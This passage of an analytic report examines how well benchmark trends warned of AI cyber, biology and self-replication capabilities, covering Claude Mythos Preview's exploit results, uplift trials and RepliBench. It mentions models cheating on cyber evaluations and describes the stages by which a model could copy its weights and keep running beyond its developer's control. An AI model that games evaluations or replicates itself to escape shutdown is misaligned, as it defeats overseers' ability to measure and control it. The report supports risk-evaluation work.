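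They argue that the first completion is a natural threshold because no model released before 2026 had managed a completion. Any other rate, such as 5%, would need its own justification, and developers could argue about it indefinitely. They also point out that OpenAI and AISI both saw a meaningful change in capability around that point.

To avoid acting on a single lucky run, they would sound the alarm only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. This safeguard doesn't work. With the method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever the model finishes even one run. For one success in ten, it is about 0.25%. In practice, the proposal is an alarm at the first success, and the chance of triggering it depends heavily on how many runs the testers make:

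| True completion rate | Chance of an alarm in 10 runs | Chance of an alarm in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

An alarm at the first success is still a sensible rule, because a model is very unlikely to finish 32 steps by guessing, as it might answer a multiple-choice question. Testers would have to check that the model finished the range without cheating, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. They should also make far more than ten runs. A full-length run of Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 50 runs would cost around $4,250, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

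Whether the alarm gives any warning depends on the harm a developer is trying to prevent. If that harm is an attack on a small, poorly protected company, the alarm would sound only once a model could already carry out the attack. An alarm set at an average of 16 steps would have been better for this purpose, because Opus 4.6 would have set it off in February 2026, but that was still only two months before Mythos Preview's first completions.

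Completing The Last Ones is an earlier step towards harm when the targets are well-defended organisations. Anterola and colleagues treat it as the lowest of several alarm levels, with higher ones for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without human help. They think AI systems have already passed the level for finding flaws in open-source software. To test attacks on hardened targets, developers need ranges with active defences, which The Last Ones lacks.

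## Claude Mythos Preview as the strongest candidate for a jump

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, but didn't release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to partners that maintain important software, only for security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes the partners as a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies.

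Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains why the company limited access to the model. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write code to exploit them. The same skill could help defenders repair software or help attackers break in, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The card adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction. In June the company released a successor in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use with cyber safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners only.

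### Two exploits against 181

The most striking evidence for a jump comes from tests on the Firefox web browser. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had reported. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't, such as run an attacker's commands. An attempt counted as a success if it read and wrote a file on the target system. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

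For Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned this experiment into a fixed benchmark. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, plus a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. It makes five attempts at an exploit from each group, or 250 in all. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports 181 working exploits and 29 more attempts that gained partial control. If those counts come from the 250 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6.

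Chance can't explain a difference that large, but the 250 attempts test a narrower range of abilities than their number suggests. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from, so a model that learns to exploit those two can go from failing nearly every run to passing most of them. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

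Anthropic also made the target easier for both models than a real browser by removing the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the program. In separate work, Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities into an exploit that got past both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's sandbox. Outsiders could check little of that work in April, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched and Anthropic therefore withheld the details.

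### Low, but not zero

Carlini and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits as near 0%. The difference between zero and near zero matters a good deal for warning, because its two working exploits are a precursor, while none would have been weak evidence of anything.

The precursor would have been easy to miss with only a few attempts. If Opus 4.6's true success rate was 0.8%, or two in 250, a tester who made ten attempts would have had a 92% chance of seeing none succeed. Anthropic found the precursor because it made hundreds of attempts. With 250, the chance of seeing at least one success rises to 87%.

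In March 2026, about a month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the two successes "concerning", even though the exploits were crude. It warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, and urged software developers to use the time they had.

The warning is less impressive as a forecast, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the people who wrote the warning may already have known that the next model was better at this. It could still help outsiders, who didn't know, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the new model's skill from Opus 4.6's results alone.

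On another of Anthropic's tests, the earlier model, Opus 4.6, really did score zero at the top tier. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never a higher one, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. On the two lowest tiers, crashes rose from about 250–275 to 595, a little more than double. A developer tracking only the top tier would have had no warning, and one tracking the lower tiers would have known that models could cause crashes but not how soon one could turn a crash into control.

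### Larger and more varied exploit tests

Two academic groups published harder exploit benchmarks after the release. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic's models. Anthropic ran those models itself, although the designers of one benchmark, ExploitBench, checked the results.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
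|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, probably of 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym, successes with the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, successes with any flaw | 36 of 898 | 226 of 898 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |

ExploitGym is probably the best guide to the size of the change, because its 898 flaws come from many projects, including the Linux kernel, and two flaws can't dominate the result. Mythos Preview's score there is about ten times Opus 4.6's, or six times if exploits of unintended flaws count. Even the lower figure is a very large gain for one model generation. The improvement was much smaller on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw.

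ExploitBench tests models on flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and divides an exploit into 16 separate capabilities that a program can check. Every model could at least trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Scoring these intermediate steps therefore captures Opus 4.6's partial progress, which a count of finished exploits would miss.

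Anthropic also tested its models on stealing simulated money from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. On 12 recent cases, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The total had been doubling every 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5, so a 75% lead equals less than a month of progress at that rate. The test is noisy because the 12 contracts varied widely in value, but the result is a reminder that the model wasn't equally far ahead on every attack skill.

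### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the argument about Mythos Preview concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Its S-shaped curve gives a model's expected score on a benchmark:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the scores at once, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The writer Benjamin Todd puts the number of benchmarks at 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

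The current trend starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI gives these scores for the first models that advanced the frontier:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

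Since September 2024 the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Extending the 14-point trend from o3 gives a score of about 161 for April 2026. When Todd wrote, Epoch AI hadn't released an official score for Mythos Preview, so comparisons with this trend had to rely on outside estimates.

### Anthropic's analysis of its own trend

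Anthropic built its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the models that had advanced its own frontier, fitted one straight line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier slope.

The ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second calculation is very fragile because the later line has only two models on it, announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been about half as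 large.

A simpler measure is the model's distance from the earlier trend line, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic warned that the score had large error bars because few of the benchmarks behind it were hard enough for the model, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

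Anthropic attributes the bend to human research. The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic did not publish the details, but it shared more of them with outside reviewers. It also noted that Mythos Preview couldn't have sped up its own development. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because new ideas still need computing power for large experiments. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or of a different kind.

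For extrapolating the trend, whether the jump will happen again matters more than whether humans or AI produced it. The next models suggested a one-time jump. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, scored almost exactly on the old trend line, and he attributes Mythos Preview's position above the line to its larger size. At the end of May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. But seven weeks is a short time, and METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which makes a purely temporary jump look less likely. The website Globaia notes that METR's finding is also based on Anthropic's version of the index.

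### The case against a jump

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accepts that Mythos Preview was a real improvement at coding but argues that people read far too much into it. He notes that METR's time horizon requires only 50% success and covers only software. He suspects that the recent gains come largely from combining models with tools that check their work, such as programs that run code, and that such methods won't carry over to less formal problems. He also cites a graph by Ramez Naam that shows Mythos Preview close to the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

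That graph is weaker evidence than an official score would be, because Naam had to convert Anthropic's internal score to Epoch AI's public scale, and a critic noticed that the graph's value for the older Claude 3 Opus didn't match the published one. METR's own series supports Marcus's position better. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its estimate from METR's 80% time horizons, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. One model can't move a fitted trend very far, but a huge leap in general software skill should have moved it more.

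Marcus's other objections have less force for cyber attacks. AISI's cyber time horizon uses an 80% success rate, and Mythos Preview still broke that trend, so a low success threshold doesn't explain the result. His point about checkable work is even a reason to expect a jump in cyber, because exploits are easy to check and exploit writing should therefore be among the first skills to improve sharply. Marcus was mostly arguing about whether the model was a step towards general intelligence, and a model can be very good at breaking into browsers without being such a step.

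Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied a modified version of the index to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement to tests of the earlier checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the later one. Several of the first comparisons also used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

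Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a jump at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily audited code library already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. The new model's advantage at finding flaws may be mostly that it is better at judging which ones are serious and raises fewer false alarms.

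### An early estimate from a coding benchmark

On the day of the announcement, a commenter on an online forum estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon from its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The commenter estimated how long the repairs took people, assumed a typical curve for how success falls with task length, and found the time horizon that would produce each score. The estimated horizon rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, a 5.7-fold increase. The two models were announced 61 days apart, so this implies a doubling every 24 days, compared with METR's January estimate of every 89 days.

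METR later reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, against about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The true increase could be larger or smaller than the one-third difference between these figures, because the Mythos Preview figure is a minimum and the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The measurements are consistent with a 34-hour horizon for Mythos Preview, and also with no increase at all. METR's result doesn't refute the 5.7-fold estimate, but it does show that nobody had good grounds for treating that estimate as a measurement.

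The commenter admitted that the method was shaky. Scores on SWE-bench Verified level off at an unknown point below 100%, and near that ceiling a few extra points could reflect almost any gain in ability. The estimate for reliable work was just as uncertain. The commenter calculated an 80% time horizon of 11 hours, while another participant guessed 2.5 to 4 hours based on a harder coding benchmark. Neither figure has much bearing on the Firefox result, because repairing software and attacking it are different tasks.

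### Near the trend and far above it

The two indexes differ less than the views of the people citing them. Mythos Preview was about five months early on Anthropic's broad index and about seven months early on Epoch AI's cyber index, though both figures are very uncertain. The change in finished exploits looks extraordinary, but a moderate gain in general skill can produce much of it.

An exploit, like the 32-step attack, fails if any essential step fails. If the steps were many and independent, going from 15 to 157 successes on ExploitGym would require the error rate per step to fall by a factor of a little under three. (This accounts for the benchmark designers' estimate, given to Epoch AI, that only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited in this way.) The Firefox result would require it to fall by a factor of about fifteen, which is hard to believe as a general improvement. More likely, Opus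 4.6 usually got stuck at one or two difficult points in exploiting the same pair of flaws, and Mythos Preview got past them. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for exploits, and credit general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

A broad index also changes little when a model improves at a skill that affects only one or two of its 37 benchmarks. Mythos Preview can therefore be fairly close to trend in general ability and still be the first model that is dangerous in this way.

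Skill at writing exploits is a better warning sign than the broad capability index, because an attacker needs a working exploit. The index still helps in deciding when to look more closely. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of very strong general capabilities, and for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. But the company couldn't tell from those signs how good the model would be at exploits.

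The developer in the hypothetical faster case had one month to spare, so even the smaller estimate, a model arriving five months early, would leave it four months short. To get more warning, it would need a test that shows partial progress on the dangerous skill itself. ExploitBench would have shown Opus 4.6 making its first progress inside the V8 sandbox, but it was published only after Mythos Preview had escaped the sandbox.

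## Biology scores across successive models

Biology scores are harder to interpret than cyber scores because someone still has to turn a correct answer into laboratory work. How to interpret them also depends heavily on the kind of test.

Models answer questions about biology or chemistry in knowledge tests and work out why an experiment went wrong in troubleshooting tests. Both are written tests and have produced long series of scores across successive models. Uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people perform a task, come closer to measuring danger, but they are slow, and the task and participants usually change from one study to the next.

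### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. Many questions include an image, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by working in a laboratory. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* lists the VCT among the three most common public benchmarks in developers' biology testing.

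*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a model scores only if it picks out every true one. Human experts answered in the same format. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues.

Expert virologists scored 21.6% under all-or-nothing marking, where scores can be low even when most individual judgments are correct. On a hypothetical question with six statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 77% of the time would get the whole question right only about 21% of the time.

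In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gone from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, scored above it, though another company's model may have passed it earlier. OpenAI's o3 followed in April and did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

The table takes its 2025 scores from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, and its 2026 scores and expert baseline from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

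| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | 21.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best biology score rose 17 points in 19 months, which doubled the odds of a correct answer. The largest single increase in the table was ten points and took more than nine months. By comparison, the odds of solving a Cybench hacking puzzle grew roughly twelvefold in one year. None of the biology increases resembles the change in exploit writing between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

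Scores rose more steeply before the period the table covers, so the table can't show whether any one model made most of that earlier gain. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models and found that the best score on the text-only questions had more than quadrupled, with o3 scoring twice as high as the experts.

SecureBio found no step change in biology with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model improved by about three points on VCT and modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. It scored about 61% on a newer version of VCT that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score on the original.

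### Changes in the test and in refusals

The VCT scores are not all directly comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's report on o3 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early variant of VCT with slightly different questions. A gap of one or two points between o3 and a later model therefore means very little.

Refusals are a bigger problem because many models decline to answer questions that look dangerous, and SecureBio excludes those questions when it calculates scores. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio reported that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, its reported score is 60%. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how it would have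 done on the refused questions.

A change in refusals can even look like a jump in capability. One SecureBio test measures whether a model can evade the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, while comparable versions of previous models had refused all of them. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have seen the score leap up from zero. But SecureBio also had versions of both Astra models without biological safeguards, and on those the score fell slightly, from 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra to 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. (OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.)

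### LAB-Bench and the unevenness of biology skills

Developers also report scores on LAB-Bench, a collection of question sets about practical research skills. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above human experts on planning DNA cloning and close to them on understanding laboratory protocols, but still below them on reading scientific figures.

Similarly, in Justen's comparison, the best scores on the cloning and protocol questions had both more than doubled, but only the cloning score had passed the experts' score. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on the protocol questions, below the expert baseline of 54%. By then models had been scoring well above virologists on VCT for about a year.

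Whether a model is "better than experts at biology" depends heavily on the questions and on how testers obtained the expert score. A different question format or stricter marking could also explain some of the gap between the protocol scores and the VCT scores. LAB-Bench is also less useful as a warning system once models score near the top of its range. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio evaluator says that many biology tests are "pretty much saturated".

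### AISI's comparison with PhD-level scientists

AISI's private tests avoid some of these difficulties because one institution has run them on models from several companies. Its two main question sets, in biology and chemistry, each have more than 280 open-ended questions. The baseline scores, from people with PhDs or equivalent experience, were 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

| Skill | Expert baseline | When a model first passed it | Best models in 2025 |
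|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | early 2024 | 60% above the experts |
| Troubleshooting from text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | mid-2024 | almost 90% above the experts |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | mid-2025 | above the experts |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the baseline, so a score 60% above a baseline of 38% is about 61%, and a score 90% above a baseline of 44% is about 84%. In 2022 the best models scored roughly 23% on the biology questions, about 40% below the experts, and the rise to 61% took around three years. Chemistry scores were lower relative to the experts but were catching up quickly.

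AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Another AI model marks them out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of them worked.

These dates are decent evidence of gradual progress. Models first passed experts at answering questions, then at troubleshooting from text, and then wrote workable protocols. They beat experts at interpreting photographs of an experiment only about a year and a half after the first of these milestones. A government following the series would have had several separate signs that models were becoming useful in a laboratory. Like AISI's cyber charts, however, these results show only the best score so far.

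The expert baseline has no special connection with danger. If AISI had recruited better experts or given them more time, models would have passed the baseline later without being any less capable.

### Developers' uplift trials

Several developers have tested whether their models help people plan something harmful. Nearly all of these trials ended with a written plan, which experts then marked.

| Model and date | Participants | Task | Effect compared with internet only |
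|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, early 2024 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students | Planning a biological threat | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Small groups of Anthropic staff and outside participants | Planning to acquire a biological weapon | Higher scores, but critical mistakes in even the best plan |
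| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | PhD-level experts | Virus reconstruction, in writing | 1.97 times the score |
| System card for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Virology and catastrophe scenarios, in writing | 0.64 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The effect probably grew over those two years, since models improved so much, and the values in the last column do rise from almost nothing to something substantial. But they can't be treated as a single trend, because the participants, tasks and marking all changed. For example, the fall in the ratio from 1.97 to 1.73 between the last two rows is not good evidence that Mythos Preview was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

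Ratios are also capped by the baseline score. If people with only the internet score 0.37 out of 1, even a perfect score with a model's help gives a ratio of only 2.7. If a developer set its threshold at a threefold effect, no result from that task and those participants could reach it.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. Even so, Anthropic's results from such a trial contributed to its choice of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Developers could better compare two generations of models by repeating the same trial on both, with participants drawn from the same pool.

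### Large effects on a computer

Two independent studies found much clearer effects on written work. In one, the AISI protocol-writing study mentioned at the start, a model raised non-experts' odds of success 4.7-fold (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times higher odds would mean a 54% success rate for the group using the model, which is 2.7 times as high.

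Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did longer coding tasks either with or without them. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). With models, they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

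Absolute accuracy was low even with models. The newsletter *Novice Uplift?* reports averages of about 5% without models and 17% with them. That is only a 3.4-fold increase, so the larger headline figure presumably comes from a different calculation. The comparison with experts was also uneven, since the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had ample time.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, because the novices overruled correct answers or didn't ask for the right help. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it will help an untrained person, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

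### The randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about practical work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

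The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the model group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a substantial benefit.

The model group did better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and it succeeded about six days earlier on one of those four, growing cells. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. As with AISI's simulated company attack, counting steps showed progress that did not appear in the count of finished attempts.

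Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that access to AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

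Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably didn't have a large effect in mid-2025. That seems right for novices on these tasks. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside the trial's interval.

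The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Detecting a rise from 6% to 12% reliably (four times out of five) would take roughly 350 people in each group. This trial had 153 people in total and cost $1.9 million.

The artificial conditions could have made the estimate too high or too low. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials, though obtaining them would be a serious obstacle for a real attacker. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and had four hours of training in using AI. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

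### Bad advice or clumsy hands

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. At the time of the trial, many people took it as evidence that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, reasoning that a chatbot can't teach manual skill.

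The reanalysis focused on a planning step that needs no manual skill, in which participants chose materials and a method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who reached this step had asked for the right materials. But many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

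This was also the only task that the model group completed less often than the internet group. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, and it covers only one task. Still, it shows how practical help could rise quickly when a model stops making one kind of error, while the VCT score might go up by only a few points.

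AISI's internal studies give some support to this more worrying reading. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures, and keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. In the randomised trial, heavier users did no better at growing cells.

### Where danger begins on a smooth curve

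Scores on written biology tests rose fairly steadily, passed experts' scores in 2024 and 2025, and kept rising. The trial in the summer of 2025 did not find the large effect that would be expected if a model that outscored experts could enable a novice to make a virus. The expert baseline was therefore an early warning for that particular danger, but how early is unknown because nobody has established which VCT score, if any, corresponds to dangerous help in a laboratory.

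According to a METR post by one of the trial's researchers, a written test could help a developer rule out serious risk as long as models did worse than experts. Once models did better, the test could no longer clearly rule out that risk, and it had never been able to clearly confirm it. The rise from 44% to 61% on VCT is entirely above the expert level, so it doesn't settle whether the models pose a serious risk.

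Participants in the trial used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only partway through. Models have since gained about 17 points on VCT and, if Rodriguez and colleagues are right, give much more reliable advice, so the trial can't show that 2026 models are safe. Still, a high written score isn't enough to show that they are dangerous, because o3 already scored twice as high as the experts and its users benefited little in the laboratory.

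Newer tests try to resemble real laboratory work more closely. In *LabBench*, a company preprint unrelated to LAB-Bench, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what experiment to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The marking follows the original laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only good choices. Even so, the result fits METR's finding in November that models are weaker at judgement than at work a computer can check. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks that uses raw experimental data instead of tidy published charts.

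The reasons that novices gained little may not apply to people with training, who can already recognise a bad answer, ask better follow-up questions and do the manual work. The written trials with PhD-level participants suggest that models help such people plan. METR's post calls for pilot studies of experts now, because these will be harder to run than the novice trial. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new.

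More laboratory trials would help to connect scores on written tests with real danger, but they are slow. The first one took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during that time. About eight months passed between its first session and publication. If the hypothetical developer from earlier relied on a trial like this every six months, waited eight months for the results, and still needed six months to build safeguards, it would need 20 months of warning, compared with the 12 it had in the faster case.

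METR's post recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still reliable. This schedule works for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even for closed models, the post advises developers to test safeguards and have them ready before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

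## AI research and self-replication scores across successive models

In biology, a person still has to carry out what the model suggests, but a model that can replicate itself or do AI research could do great damage without anyone's help. If a model can copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control, the developer may be unable to switch off the copies. A model that can do AI research can speed up the development of its successors, which would make scores in every other area rise faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that a large speed-up of this kind could make extreme and risky capabilities emerge suddenly. Even a smooth trend in cyber or biology scores would then be a poor guide to the following year's scores.

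### RepliBench

AISI tracks self-replication with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its 20 tests cover four parts of self-replication: obtaining a copy of the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the copy there, and keeping it running. Some tasks require the model to pass financial services' identity checks, and others require it to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI has published scores over time for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The odds of success rose at least 28-fold in about two and a half years, or roughly fourfold a year. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, they rose about twelvefold a year. The two end points don't show whether a single model accounted for a large part of the gain.

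The average also doesn't show which stages are weak. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine it ran on. A model has to get through every stage to replicate, so the weak stages matter most. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four only about 7% of the time. If its successor reaches 60% on each of the later stages, the average rises to 75%, while the chance of completing all four quadruples to about 29%.

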